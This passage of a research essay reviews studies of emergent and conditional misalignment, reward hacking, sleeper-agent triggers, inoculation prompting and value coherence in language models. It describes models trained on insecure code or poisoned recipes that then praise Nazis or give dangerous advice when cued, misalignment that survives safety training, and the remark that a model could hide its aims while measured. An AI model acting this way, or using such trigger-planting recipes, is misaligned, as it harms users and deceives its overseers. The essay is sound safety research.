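The recent work starts from a finding that Jan Betley and colleagues published in 2025, which *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) recounts. Betley's team fine-tuned GPT-4o on programming tasks in which every answer contained insecure code that the user had not asked for and was not warned about. Afterwards the model also behaved badly in conversations unrelated to programming. It praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice. Broad harmful behaviour after training on a narrow set of harmful examples is called *emergent misalignment*.

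The team measured the effect by asking the model eight open-ended questions, including how to make a quick buck and what it would do if it ruled the world. The model gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, and 65% of the time when the prompt also resembled a coding task.

Training on secure code did not have this effect. Neither did training on the same insecure code when the user gave a good reason for requesting it, such as teaching a class. The team suggested that an assistant can meet such a request without bad intentions, so these examples don't push the model towards malice in general.

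Emergent misalignment is good evidence that behaviours in different contexts are coupled, because the model's medical advice changed even though nobody trained it on medical questions. The coupling is only partial, since the misalignment was about three times as common near the training context. In the toy model of homework and scams, training on one context likewise changed both a shared weight and a weight tied to that context. Dubiński and colleagues propose a similar explanation for real models, in which fine-tuning lowers the loss partly by shifting the model's general tendencies and partly by tying new tendencies to cues such as code templates.

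The training method may explain some of the coupling. Engineers often fine-tune with *LoRA*, which leaves the original weights $W$ alone and adds the product of two thin matrices:

$$W' = W + BA.$$

Here $B$ has $r$ columns and $A$ has $r$ rows, and the engineer chooses the *rank* $r$. For a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 weights, a rank of 50 means training about 410,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million. Cundy (2025), in *Why does training on insecure code make models broadly misaligned?*, tried ranks from 2 to 512 and found the most misalignment at around 50. Cundy's explanation is that a restricted update can produce insecure code more easily by changing the model's whole character than by teaching it a separate skill. If so, the lowest rank should have produced the most misalignment, but it didn't. Perhaps a rank-2 update is too small to teach the model much.

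Other work suggests that broad misalignment is easier to learn than narrow misalignment. Dubiński and colleagues report that Soligo and colleagues (2026) found that the two correspond to different directions in a model's internal activity, and that fine-tuning arrives at the broad one by default.

### Mixing harmful and ordinary examples

A developer is unlikely to train a model on harmful examples alone, but a few might slip into a large dataset made up mostly of ordinary ones. To test the effect of such a mixture, Dubiński and colleagues built a set of recipes in which every fish or seafood dish contained something poisonous and every other dish was safe. The recipe for baked cod, for example, called for a tablespoon of crushed oleander leaves. They fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on mixtures with 10%, 20% or 30% poisonous recipes.

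They then asked the eight standard questions, and a version of each that mentioned fish or the sea. After training on data that was 20% poisonous recipes, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 4.3% of the time when asked how to make a quick buck in the maritime industry. The rate was 8.7% when the user was bored on a fishing trip, and 1.4% when the user was choosing historical guests for a seafood dinner. The rate was 0% on the ordinary versions of these three questions. The model also did as well as the original GPT-4o on a standard test of truthfulness.

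This is *conditional misalignment*, harmful behaviour that appears only when a prompt shares features with the harmful training examples. The behaviour was less confined to such prompts in GPT-4.1, which gave some misaligned answers to ordinary questions even with only 10% poisonous recipes.

A second experiment mixed the insecure code with ordinary conversations, with answers from GPT-4.1. As a cue, Dubiński and colleagues added an instruction to fill in a template and format the answer as a Python string. With 20% insecure code in the mixture, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to cued prompts 22.3% of the time, and GPT-4.1 did so 31.2% of the time. With 90% insecure code, the rates were 25.0% and 43.3%. Without the cue, the rates never exceeded 0.4% for GPT-4o and 2.1% for GPT-4.1 in any of these mixtures.

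A small share of ordinary conversation removed nearly all the misalignment on ordinary questions, but even a large share left much of it when the cue was present. Some misalignment remained even with 5% insecure code. Embedding a question in code for a web application also triggered it, as did mentioning that the user was a Python programmer, though less strongly.

The totals don't show that, for some questions, GPT-4o's misalignment peaked at an intermediate share of insecure code and fell as the share rose further. Dubiński and colleagues trained six models at several of these mixtures to check that this wasn't due to chance. More harmful data therefore doesn't always lead to more harm in a given context. Dubiński and colleagues don't explain the pattern in detail.

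The same overall pattern appeared with DeepSeek-V3.1, a model from a different company, and when bad advice about security replaced the insecure code. In that case, the cue was a request to explain things as if to a complete beginner, which many users might make innocently.

Like the toy model in joint training, these models learned opposite dispositions for different contexts. That counts against the idea that training on a single loss removes context-dependent values regardless of the data. The ordinary examples taught the models to behave well in conversation, but nothing in the data penalised misalignment in coding, and the coding examples kept reinforcing it.

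Misalignment may stay confined to its context even without ordinary examples in the training data. *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment* describes training Qwen, Llama and Gemma models only on harmful examples with triggers, to test whether a trigger alone can confine the behaviour. As its title indicates, the paper treats containment as a basic feature of emergent misalignment and not merely a result of contrast with ordinary examples.

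### Ordinary training after harmful training

The mixtures show that contextual dispositions can form together, but not whether they last once the harmful examples stop. To test this, Dubiński and colleagues first fine-tuned GPT-4o on only insecure code, using the same settings as the 2025 study. Then, in separate runs, they fine-tuned it on 100, 1,000 or 10,000 ordinary conversations. The largest run took 2,500 updates of four examples each. They repeated every run with three random seeds and asked each of the eight questions 100 times, with and without the coding cue.

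After 10,000 conversations, the model gave misaligned answers 0.41% of the time with the coding cue, and about a tenth as often without it. The 2025 study gives an idea of where the rates started, because it used the same model, code and settings. The models trained on mixtures give another comparison:

| Training of GPT-4o | Without a coding cue | With a coding cue |
|---|---|---|
| Insecure code only (2025 study) | 20% | 65% |
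| 90% insecure code, 10% conversation | below 0.4% | 25.0% |
| 20% insecure code, 80% conversation | below 0.4% | 22.3% |
| Insecure code, then 10,000 conversations | 0.1% or less | 0.41% |

The 2025 study used a somewhat different coding cue, so its 65% is only a rough guide to the starting rate of misalignment with the cue. If the rate did start at 65%, the ordinary training removed more than 99% of the misalignment in the coding context, and even with a starting rate of 25%, it removed more than 98%.

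The remaining misalignment was small enough that chance might explain it. Three models, trained with different seeds, each answered eight questions 100 times, giving 2,400 answers in total, so 0.41% is about ten misaligned answers, compared with one or two without the cue. A gap of that size would be unusual if the cue made no difference. However, the ten answers came from only two of the eight questions and only three models, so they are weaker evidence than ten independent observations would be.

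Replications make it less likely that the remaining misalignment is due to chance. After training on 10,000 ordinary conversations, GPT-4.1 gave no misaligned answers without the cue but still gave some with it. Dubiński and colleagues saw the same pattern when they took the ordinary conversations from a different dataset. DeepSeek-V3.1 still gave some misaligned answers with the cue after training on the largest set, about 43,000 conversations. The remaining misalignment is probably real, and it would matter in a widely used product. At a rate of 0.41%, a million questions of this kind in that format would get about 4,000 misaligned answers.

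Training in one context removed almost all of the harmful behaviour in another, as unification would predict. For the debate about unification, this large drop matters more than the harmful behaviour that remained. The conversations differed from the coding tasks in both form and subject, so the rate with the cue should have stayed near its starting point if training left a disposition intact whenever the data omitted its context.

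The fall is also much larger than in any of the mixtures, although they contained plenty of ordinary conversation. In a mixture, the insecure code keeps appearing, and training on it restores the disposition whenever training on conversation weakens it, which doesn't happen when the two are trained in sequence. A contextual disposition may therefore persist mainly because the data keep supporting it, and fade fairly quickly when they stop.

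But there is a harder test of the rival prediction than the sequential experiment. After training on insecure code alone, GPT-4o misbehaved in ordinary conversation too, so the later training could correct that misbehavior, and the correction carried over to coding. A disposition confined to coding would not raise the loss on ordinary conversations, so training on them would push against it less. The models trained on mixtures had dispositions like this. If they were trained on 10,000 further conversations, their rate of misbehavior with the coding cue might fall much less.

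### Reinforcement learning on chat and agents

Much more misalignment survived in a study closer to commercial practice, which Dubiński and colleagues also describe. MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) studied models that had learned to *reward hack*, or earn a high score without doing the task properly. The models learned this during reinforcement learning in the kind of environments that Anthropic uses to train its products, and broader misalignment followed. The researchers then gave the models safety training, using reinforcement learning from human feedback on chat-like prompts.

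Misalignment disappeared on tests that resembled chat, but up to 70% of the earlier misalignment remained on tests where the model acted as an agent, carrying out a task over many steps. MacDiarmid and colleagues called this *context-dependent misalignment*. The 70% is the highest figure from several tests, so it reflects the worst failure of the safety training to carry over rather than the typical result.

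In both this study and the sequential experiment, researchers trained away misalignment in conversation and tested for it elsewhere, but the share that survived differed greatly. This may be partly because the test contexts were not equally similar to the training conversations. The coding cue changed only the format of a question about, say, gender roles, and the later training covered questions of that general kind. Running a program and fixing its errors has much less in common with a chat. The training methods also differed, with Dubiński and colleagues using supervised fine-tuning and MacDiarmid and colleagues using reinforcement learning.

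Before either study, Hubinger and colleagues deliberately trained models to misbehave only when a trigger appeared (*Sleeper Agents*, 2024). The behaviour survived several kinds of later safety training.

### Cues that nobody chose

Contextual behaviour also appears in commercial models, where no experimenter planted it. *Chunky Post-Training* (Murray, Qi and colleagues, 2026) collects examples. Asked whether 5 + 8 = 13, Claude Haiku 4.5 replied that this was incorrect and that the correct answer was 13. Claude Opus 4.5 treated a parent's message about a child locked in a room as a riddle. GPT-5.1 answered a vague message containing several "if" clauses by writing a program.

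To find such cases, Murray and colleagues built a search tool that needs no access to a model's weights. It generates hundreds of prompts from random combinations of features, such as "in Russian" or "about cars". A second model scores how inappropriate each reply is. The tool then generates new prompts mostly from the highest-scoring features and repeats the process up to 20 times.

To check that the failures weren't flukes, researchers rewrote each of the top prompts in 20 ways and sampled 100 replies to each version. The failures still typically occurred in tens of per cent of replies. Because the tool looks for the worst cases, these figures don't show how often ordinary users would encounter the failures.

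Murray and colleagues suspect the cause is that developers assemble post-training data from separate blocks, each meant to teach a particular behaviour. A block usually has incidental features too, such as a typical phrasing, and the model may learn to respond to those. Companies keep their data private, so the researchers could not confirm this for the commercial models. Instead, they traced the causes in Tülu 3, a model whose developers published all of its roughly 940,000 fine-tuning examples.

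About 11,000 of Tülu 3's training examples taught it to push back against users. Around 250 of these asked about inventions that never happened, such as when James Watt invented the aeroplane. The trained model also rejected true claims in the same format. For example, it denied that Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod. When Murray and colleagues trained new models without those 250 examples, or added examples that accepted true inventions, the models rejected true claims less often but still rejected more than 90% of the false ones.

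Removing the rest of the block also made the models less likely to contradict users in general. So the behaviour depended partly on a specific cue and partly on a tendency that other data had strengthened, much as emergent misalignment did.

Some of these cued behaviours survived later training. In one mathematics dataset, the questions often used LaTeX, a system for typesetting formulas, and the answers often used a Python library. Tülu 3 can't run that library, so it sometimes invented the results. When the researchers added LaTeX to questions from another source, without changing what they asked, the model used the library 50% more and got more answers wrong. The effect persisted even after reinforcement learning that rewarded correct mathematics answers.

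That persistence is surprising, because the later training rewarded accuracy in nearly the same context. The model may have got enough of those problems right that the training only weakly discouraged the habit. Murray and colleagues also found that reinforcement learning could strengthen a cued behaviour as well as weaken it.

A developer who knows the cue can add examples that correct the response to it, but cues can be hard to guess. Dubiński and colleagues show this difficulty with *inoculation prompting*, a technique for limiting emergent misalignment. During training, the developer adds an instruction that explains the bad behaviour, such as "You are a malicious, evil assistant", and then leaves it out when people use the model. The model should learn to misbehave only when told to.

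In GPT-4.1, this removed most of the misalignment on ordinary questions asked without an instruction. But the misalignment came back under some harmless instructions, including "You are a direct, honest assistant". The same instructions did not cause misalignment in the original GPT-4.1 or in models trained on secure code.

Another test used a small set of answers that matched Adolf Hitler's biography, such as naming Wagner as a favourite composer, all in a distinctive format. The inoculating instruction was "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". After training, most of the models rarely or never called themselves Hitler without an instruction, even in that format. With the original instruction, they nearly always did. Many also did so when given the opposite instruction, "Never adopt any unexpected characters". When a different inoculating instruction was used in training, only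 close paraphrases of it brought the persona back.

### When does training erase earlier behaviour?

Researchers have studied the opposite problem, catastrophic forgetting, for decades. McCloskey and Cohen described it in 1989, and it still affects large language models, although it is less severe in bigger networks with more pretraining. A common remedy limits how far training can move the weights that mattered most for earlier tasks. This research mostly measures the loss of skills, such as answering science questions, and seldom examines changes in a model's values.

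In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared how much a model forgets under supervised fine-tuning and under reinforcement learning. They trained a language model with 3 billion weights on mathematics, chemistry questions or using software tools, and a robot-control model on picking up a can. Then they tested the models on unrelated abilities that the original models had. Because settings such as the learning rate affect forgetting, they trained dozens of models with each method and compared those that had learned the new task equally well.

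Reinforcement learning improved performance on the new task and hardly affected the model's older abilities. Supervised fine-tuning reached similar performance on the new task, but the model lost much more of what it could do before. The difference was largest in mathematics, where even small gains from supervised fine-tuning came with a sharp drop in other abilities.

The best predictor of forgetting was how far training had changed the model's answers to the new task. Shenfeld and colleagues measured this change with the *KL divergence*, which compares the probabilities that the original model $\pi_0$ and the trained model $\pi$ give to each answer $y$:

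$$KL(\pi_0\|\pi) = \sum_y \pi_0(y)\,\log\frac{\pi_0(y)}{\pi(y)}.$$

Suppose a question has two right answers and one wrong one, and the original model gives them probabilities of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2. Training could make the model right 98% of the time by moving these to 0.735, 0.245 and 0.02, which keeps the 3:1 ratio between the right answers. The divergence from the original model is then 0.30. Training could also give the second right answer 0.96 and the other two 0.02 each. The model would be right just as often, but the divergence would be 2.19, about seven times as large.

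Supervised fine-tuning can easily produce the second result if whoever wrote the examples happened to prefer the second answer. Reinforcement learning tends to produce something closer to the first result. It is usually *on-policy*, meaning that the model learns from answers it has just written. Answers that the model rarely writes are therefore seldom strengthened, and the updates mostly strengthen right answers that it already favoured.

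To test this explanation, Shenfeld and colleagues used a small network that was shown a handwritten digit and had to output any digit of the same parity, even or odd. In this test, the KL divergence explained 96% of the variation in forgetting. When they used supervised fine-tuning on the correct answers closest to the network's original outputs, it caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning. So reinforcement learning's advantage came from staying close to the original outputs, which supervised fine-tuning could also do.

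The relationship was weaker in the language models, where the divergence explained 71% of the variation in forgetting. Other measures, such as the total change in the weights or the share of weights that changed, did not consistently predict forgetting. This fits the earlier finding that reinforcement learning can change a model's behaviour while appearing to leave most weights unchanged.

If values behave like skills in this respect, later supervised fine-tuning would weaken old dispositions, good and bad, more than on-policy reinforcement learning would. This might help explain why so little misalignment survived in the sequential experiment and so much survived safety training by reinforcement learning. But those two studies differed in many other ways, and nobody has compared the two methods with everything else held constant.

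On-policy training may also create fewer unwanted dispositions. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 to give wrong answers to trivia questions, using prompts that told it to do so. When they added the same instruction to the eight standard questions, a model trained on its own wrong answers gave misaligned responses 11.6% of the time, compared with 21.6% for one trained on another model's answers. The advantage was substantial in DeepSeek-V3.1 but did not appear in Qwen3-32B. The models learned by imitating stored answers, without reinforcement learning, so these experiments reproduce only part of on-policy training.

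The link between divergence and forgetting also suggests why some contextual dispositions would be hard to train away. More training on questions a model already answers well barely changes its answers, so the divergence stays small. If the link holds, this training also has little effect on everything else the model has learned.

### Values or cued habits?

How relevant these results are to competing values depends on whether the training instilled values or habits. A system that has learned to value an outcome should find another way to reach it when the usual one fails, as the baby did when it searched for juice. A habit is a response that follows a cue regardless of the outcome.

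Most of the behaviours that Murray and colleagues found look like habits. A model that calls a sum incorrect and then repeats the same answer as its correction is hardly pursuing an outcome. The training data contained a pattern of contradicting the user, and something about the question triggered that pattern.

Emergent misalignment is harder to classify. Training on poisonous recipes also affected advice about money and boredom. The harmful answers shared the malice or recklessness of the training examples but little of their wording. This is a broader effect than one would expect from a simple habit of adding poison to food.

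One explanation is that training shifts the model towards a character, or *persona*, that would give such answers. Dubiński and colleagues suggest that their models learned "conditional personas" and cite other work supporting the general idea. Wang and colleagues (2025) found internal features of a misaligned persona that control the effect. Vaugrante and colleagues (2026) found that emergently misaligned models rate themselves as more harmful, and that these ratings fall after corrective training.

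A persona might come with values, or it might be only a way of talking. A model can write convincing lines for a villain without pursuing the villain's goals. The eight questions can't distinguish between these possibilities because each allows only one reply. The model gets no feedback on whether its bad advice worked, so the questions can't show whether it would try something else if the advice failed.

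The strange triggers are weaker evidence for habits than they may seem. An instruction that forbids unexpected characters gives a model no sensible reason to adopt a Hitler persona, which suggests that the model responded to familiar words without regard to their meaning. But a contextual value can also have an arbitrary cue. Seeing a brand's logo may make someone want juice, and that desire can still guide a real search for it. To tell a value from a habit, one has to look at what happens after the cue takes effect.

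Tests of agents come closest to showing this, because an agent acts over many steps and sees the results. Some of the misalignment that survived in MacDiarmid and colleagues' work appeared in these tests. Qureshi, summarising an interview with Owain Evans, who worked on both the 2025 and 2026 misalignment studies, raises the possibility that reward hacking reflects a motivation to maximise reward that is not fully integrated into the assistant's persona. Such a motivation would be a contextual value in the full sense. But a model could also learn a separate trick for each kind of test it cheats on, and these tricks would be habits rather than values.

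Values and habits can escape further training in the same ways, but the difference between them matters more to the argument for unification. Value compilation has nothing to merge in a habit with no aim, so such a habit could survive long after an agent's actual values had merged into one.

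## Do values become more unified as models grow?

If training tends to merge a network's values, the largest and most heavily trained models should have the most unified values. Two studies that bear on this seem to disagree, but both can be right because they measure different things under the name "coherence". Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, found that language models' preferences fit together better as the models become more capable. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, found that models' errors become less consistent the longer they reason, and that on hard questions larger models are sometimes less consistent than smaller ones.

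### Three meanings of coherence

The argument for unification is about whether an agent has *a single goal*, meaning that it works towards the same outcome in every context. This is different from having *consistent preferences*, where one ranking accounts for the agent's choices, and from having *repeatable behaviour*, where the agent does the same thing each time it faces the same situation.

The model that handles a factory's paperwork might have to choose between accurate records, a satisfied manager and low costs, two at a time. It might always choose accuracy over the manager, the manager over costs, and costs over accuracy. Those choices are repeatable, but no ranking fits them because they form a cycle. Alternatively, it might rank accuracy first, the manager second and costs third, but choose the higher of two adjacent goals only 70% of the time. The ranking then describes its choices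 on average, although individual answers vary.

It might also follow that ranking every time in conversation, but put costs first and accuracy last whenever it works inside the accounting software. A test in either setting alone would find consistent preferences and repeatable behaviour. Only a comparison of the two would reveal the different goals.

A system can have a single goal and still behave differently each time. For example, someone who cares only about winning at rock-paper-scissors should choose moves at random, because an opponent could exploit any pattern.

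### How well does one ranking fit?

Mazeika and colleagues tested whether models have consistent preferences, using 500 short descriptions of possible outcomes, such as receiving a kayak, a 10% fall in global poverty, and Japan granting citizenship to some AIs. Each prompt showed the model two outcomes and asked which it would prefer, allowing only "A" or "B" as an answer. They usually repeated each prompt ten times, and they swapped the options to cancel any preference for a letter. Since 500 outcomes make 124,750 pairs, they tested only some of them, using a program that kept choosing new pairs and favoured outcomes that seemed close in value or that they had rarely compared.

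They then fitted a *utility function*, which gives each outcome a number so that preferred outcomes get higher ones. To allow for inconsistent answers, each outcome $x$ has an average utility $\mu_x$ and a variance $\sigma_x^2$, and the probability of choosing $x$ over $y$ is

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_x-\mu_y}{\sqrt{\sigma_x^2+\sigma_y^2}}\right),$$

with $\Phi$ meaning the same as in Fisher's formula for mutations. If the averages are 1 and 0 and both variances are 0.5, the model should choose $x$ about 84% of the time. A utility function fits well if it correctly predicts choices that played no part in the fitting.

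The study covered 18 open models and 5 proprietary ones, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, all released in 2024 or earlier. More capable models had firmer preferences, and the fitted utilities predicted their choices more accurately. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of the sampled sets of three outcomes formed a cycle, in which the model preferred A to B, B to C, and C to A. Random choices would have produced cycles 25% of the time.

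Other tests showed the same trend. The value that more capable models gave a gamble was closer to the average value of its possible outcomes, weighted by probability. Mazeika and colleagues could also estimate a model's utilities from its internal activity with a linear formula, and this worked better in larger models.

Mazeika and colleagues tested whether models' choices in A-or-B questions predicted their answers to open-ended ones, such as which painting to save from a museum fire. They fitted utilities to the A-or-B choices, then checked whether each open-ended answer was the option with the highest utility. The largest models gave that option just over 60% of the time, so even for them the ranking failed to predict a large minority of open-ended answers.

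Consistent preferences were fairly easy to change. Mazeika and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on the choices of a simulated citizens' assembly, and its agreement with the assembly's majority rose from 73.2% to 90.6% on questions left out of training. The training and test questions drew on the same 373 outcomes, so the increase mostly shows that the new preferences carried over to new pairings of familiar outcomes. The model also showed less political bias on a range of US policies, which suggests a somewhat wider effect.

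### Wording, order and context

A ranking is weak evidence of a model's values if it changes with the phrasing of the question. Mazeika and colleagues translated their questions into six other languages, introduced typing errors, rephrased the request and relabelled the options. The utilities of GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, the two models they checked, stayed strongly correlated across these changes. But strongly correlated utilities can still rank many pairs of outcomes differently. If utilities follow a normal distribution, a correlation of 0.95 between two versions of the questions means that about one pair in ten changes order.

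When a preference was weak, GPT-4o tended to answer "A" and Claude 3.5 Sonnet "B", whichever outcomes the letters stood for. Mazeika and colleagues interpret this as the models' way of expressing indifference when they have to choose. As evidence, they show that the utilities fit better if the answers for both orders of the options are averaged into a 50–50 split. But averaging would also improve the fit if position simply biased a weak preference, because the bias would cancel out.

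Wording also affects other kinds of answers. Hägele and colleagues cite work by Romanou and colleagues (2026), in which rewording that kept the meaning lowered models' accuracy by up to 12%. In an extreme example from Hägele and colleagues' own tests, Claude Sonnet 4 switched between two answers to a question about being disconnected on almost every attempt, although the wording stayed the same.

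Changes in context are more relevant to the debate about contextual values than changes in wording. Mazeika and colleagues placed some of their questions after long passages of software code, and the model's utilities hardly changed. But the code was unrelated to the choices and gave the model no new role, so a relevant cue might still bring out a different ranking.

Another of their experiments comes closer to such a cue. They told Llama-3.3-70B that it was a particular American politician and fitted utilities to its answers. The utilities for Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez correlated at 0.98, while those for Sanders and Donald Trump correlated at only 0.13. One sentence in the prompt can therefore produce a very different ranking from the same weights. Playing a politician on request is not the same as sharing the politician's values, but fine-tuning can also tie such a change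 to a cue that doesn't ask for a role, as it does in conditional misalignment.

A model's statements may also conflict with its ranking. GPT-4o's utilities implied that it would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life, but Mazeika and colleagues note that the model may deny any such preference if asked directly.

### How a compromise can pass for a single aim

Suppose the factory model can complete a form in three ways, which score 3, 2 and 1 for accuracy and 0, 1.5 and 3 for pleasing the manager. If the two values count equally, the totals are 3, 3.5 and 4, and the model ranks the third way first. If a mention of safety makes accuracy count three times as much, the totals become 9, 7.5 and 6, and the ranking reverses. Each ranking is complete and has no cycles, so a utility function would fit either one perfectly. A test that always used the same prompt would keep the balance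 between the values fixed, so their compromise would look like a single set of preferences.

Dulberg and colleagues built a simulated animal from four separate learners. It would also pass such a test, because one list of total values would explain its choices at any given levels of its needs.

The scarcity of circular preferences is only weak evidence against some kinds of internal conflict. If a model made each choice by majority vote among three values, its preferences could be circular even if each value ranked the outcomes consistently. With three unrelated rankings, this happens in only about 6% of sets of three outcomes, and it is rarer if the values often agree. Many of the outcomes tested are easy to rank. For example, nearly any value would favour a kayak over an asteroid impact. A rate below 1% is therefore compatible with several values that mostly agree on these outcomes.

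Developers may not want one fixed ranking of values. Zhou, Chen and He (2026), in *Contextual Multi-Objective Optimization*, argue that a single score can replace several objectives only if, among other conditions, their relative importance is stable across contexts. Privacy, for instance, may be a mild preference in one task and an absolute limit in another. A model trained to respect that difference would need priorities that change with context, and these could come from one broad principle or from several separate values.

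### Bias, variance and the "hot mess"

Hägele and colleagues studied repeatable behaviour, and only in connection with mistakes. They gave a model the same question at least 30 times and split its error into two parts. *Bias* is the error in its average answer, and *variance* is the spread of its answers around that average. *Error-incoherence* is the share of the total error that comes from variance:

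$$\text{error-incoherence} = \frac{\sum_i \text{variance}_i}{\sum_i \left(\text{bias}_i^2 + \text{variance}_i\right)},$$

where the sums run over the questions. (An earlier version of the paper called this simply "incoherence".)

Suppose the right answer to a question is A, and we measure error by squared differences in probability. A model that always answers B has a squared bias of 2 and no variance, so its error-incoherence is 0. A model that answers A 40% of the time, and B, C and D 20% each, has a squared bias of 0.48 and a variance of 0.72, so its error-incoherence is 0.6. For multiple-choice questions, Hägele and colleagues mainly used a version of this measure based on KL divergence, but they found similar patterns with squared differences.

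The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini and o4-mini, all released in 2025, and the open Qwen3 family. The tasks included graduate-level science questions, 500 programming problems, and questions about a model's attitude to being shut down or modified. Across the tasks, error-incoherence was higher on questions that a model reasoned about for longer.

Harder questions take longer, so difficulty could explain this pattern. Hägele and colleagues also compared attempts at the same question, dividing them at the median length. The longer attempts had clearly higher error-incoherence, although their accuracy was about the same. Giving models a larger reasoning budget slightly lowered error-incoherence, except in Sonnet 4. Averaging several attempts lowered it much more. With o4-mini, the variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of attempts averaged, up to 32, while the bias stayed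 the same.

In the Qwen3 family, tested up to 32 billion weights, error-incoherence fell with model size on easy questions. It tended to rise with size on the hardest ones, but that trend was noisy. Reasoning length predicted error-incoherence better than model size did.

Hägele and colleagues found a cleaner trend in small transformers, with between 47,000 and 5 million weights, that they trained to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a four-dimensional bowl. They ran each model for 2,048 steps from each of 4,096 starting points. Larger models ended up closer to the lowest point, and bias fell much faster with size than variance did. They conclude that the models learned the right objective sooner than they learned to pursue it reliably. These models had no randomness in their output, so variance here means the spread across starting points, not across repeated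 attempts at the same problem.

### What the critics object to

In *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, a February 2026 forum post, RobertM objects that a ratio doesn't measure the amount of harm. A model with a tiny variance and an even tinier bias would count as highly incoherent, though it almost never failed. A rock would count as coherent because it always does the same thing. RobertM also thinks the results on model size are weaker than the original publicity suggested. In the Gemma 3 family, for example, error-incoherence fell with size in four of the five groups of questions and rose slightly in the hardest.

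The measure also tends to rise as a model improves. If a program passes a test with probability $p$, its squared bias is $(1-p)^2$ and its variance is $p(1-p)$, so its error-incoherence on that test is $p$. A model that passes 90% of the time therefore scores 0.9, compared with 0.1 for one that passes 10% of the time. Pooling tests of unequal difficulty complicates this, but a more capable model can score as more incoherent just because it fails less often. This effect can't explain the main result for reasoning length, since models were less accurate on the multiple-choice questions that took them longest.

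*Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* offers a different explanation for that result. A short chain of plausible reasoning may support only one or two of the possible answers to a question, while a long one could support any of them. Longer attempts would then vary more because of the question, regardless of which model answered it.

Sohl-Dickstein and his co-authors agreed with some of the criticism. Replying to RobertM's post, they suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more precise name and accepted that some of their writing had overstated the implications for alignment. Sohl-Dickstein still expects measured trends in the parts of error to predict the behaviour of superintelligent systems better than thought experiments do. The revised paper still concludes that future failures are more likely to resemble industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong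 goal.

A commenter gave a better reason to take variance seriously. A highly capable agent with one wrong goal would usually know the best way to reach it, so its failures should resemble each other. Widely varying failures in very capable models would therefore be some evidence against a single wrong goal. RobertM replied that a model hiding its aims could look friendly and erratic while anyone was measuring it.

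### Noise without rival values

Variance is evidence against a single wrong goal, but it is much weaker evidence for rival values. An agent with only one aim can make small random mistakes, which add up over a long task unless something corrects them. Suppose its squared bias is 4 and each step adds 0.1 to the variance. Variance then makes up 20% of the error after 10 steps and 71% after 100, although the aim never changed. *The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* likewise argues that the overall figure combines failures with different causes and remedies.

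Rival values may also produce no variance. If a question's subject triggers the same contextual value on every attempt, the model will give the same wrong answer all 30 times, and the error will be measured as pure bias. If the trigger is something that varies between attempts, the same value will show up as variance. On the science questions, Hägele and colleagues varied the worked examples that came before each question, so the variance they measured could include responses to those examples as well as chance.

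Only a small survey in the study directly addressed the idea of a single goal. Five people ranked 60 animals, people, institutions and AI models by intelligence, and six others ranked them by coherence, meaning how well one fixed set of goals explained their behaviour. Those ranked as more intelligent tended to be ranked as less coherent. These rankings are opinions, and comparing things as different as Google and a nematode doesn't predict what training will do to a network. But a reader of RobertM's post offered a plausible explanation for the pattern, which is that greater ability lets an agent take on more projects, and these need not have much to do with each other. An infant can do only a few things, nearly all of which help it get fed or rested, while an adult can take up acrobatics without fitting it into any larger plan.

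### Model size and length of training

A model can become more capable by gaining weights or by training for longer, and these may affect its values differently. Extra weights give a network more room for special cases and more directions for keeping activity from different contexts separate. Longer training gives weight decay and any bias towards simplicity more time to act, as in grokking. Greater size could therefore preserve contextual values while longer training merged them. But the opposite could also happen. Value systematization would require a network to represent a broad principle, which a large network may be able to do when a small one can't, and longer training gives a network more chances to learn exceptions.

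Neither study separates the two effects in language models. Mazeika and colleagues describe the trend as one of scale, but they often plot their results against scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. A high score can come from more weights, more text or better post-training. Their models include three versions of Llama with 70 billion weights each, so any difference between those three must come from something other than size.

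The Qwen3 models are a better comparison because they share an architecture, but their training could still differ from one size to another. Hägele and colleagues found that accuracy rose more steeply with size in the Qwen3 versions trained to reason than in the ordinary instruction-following ones. If values behave similarly, the effect of adding weights will depend on the training that follows.

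The small transformers best isolate the effect of size, because they all trained on the same data for about 65,000 steps. However, they can't show the effect of longer training. They also had only one objective to learn, so they had no competing values to merge.
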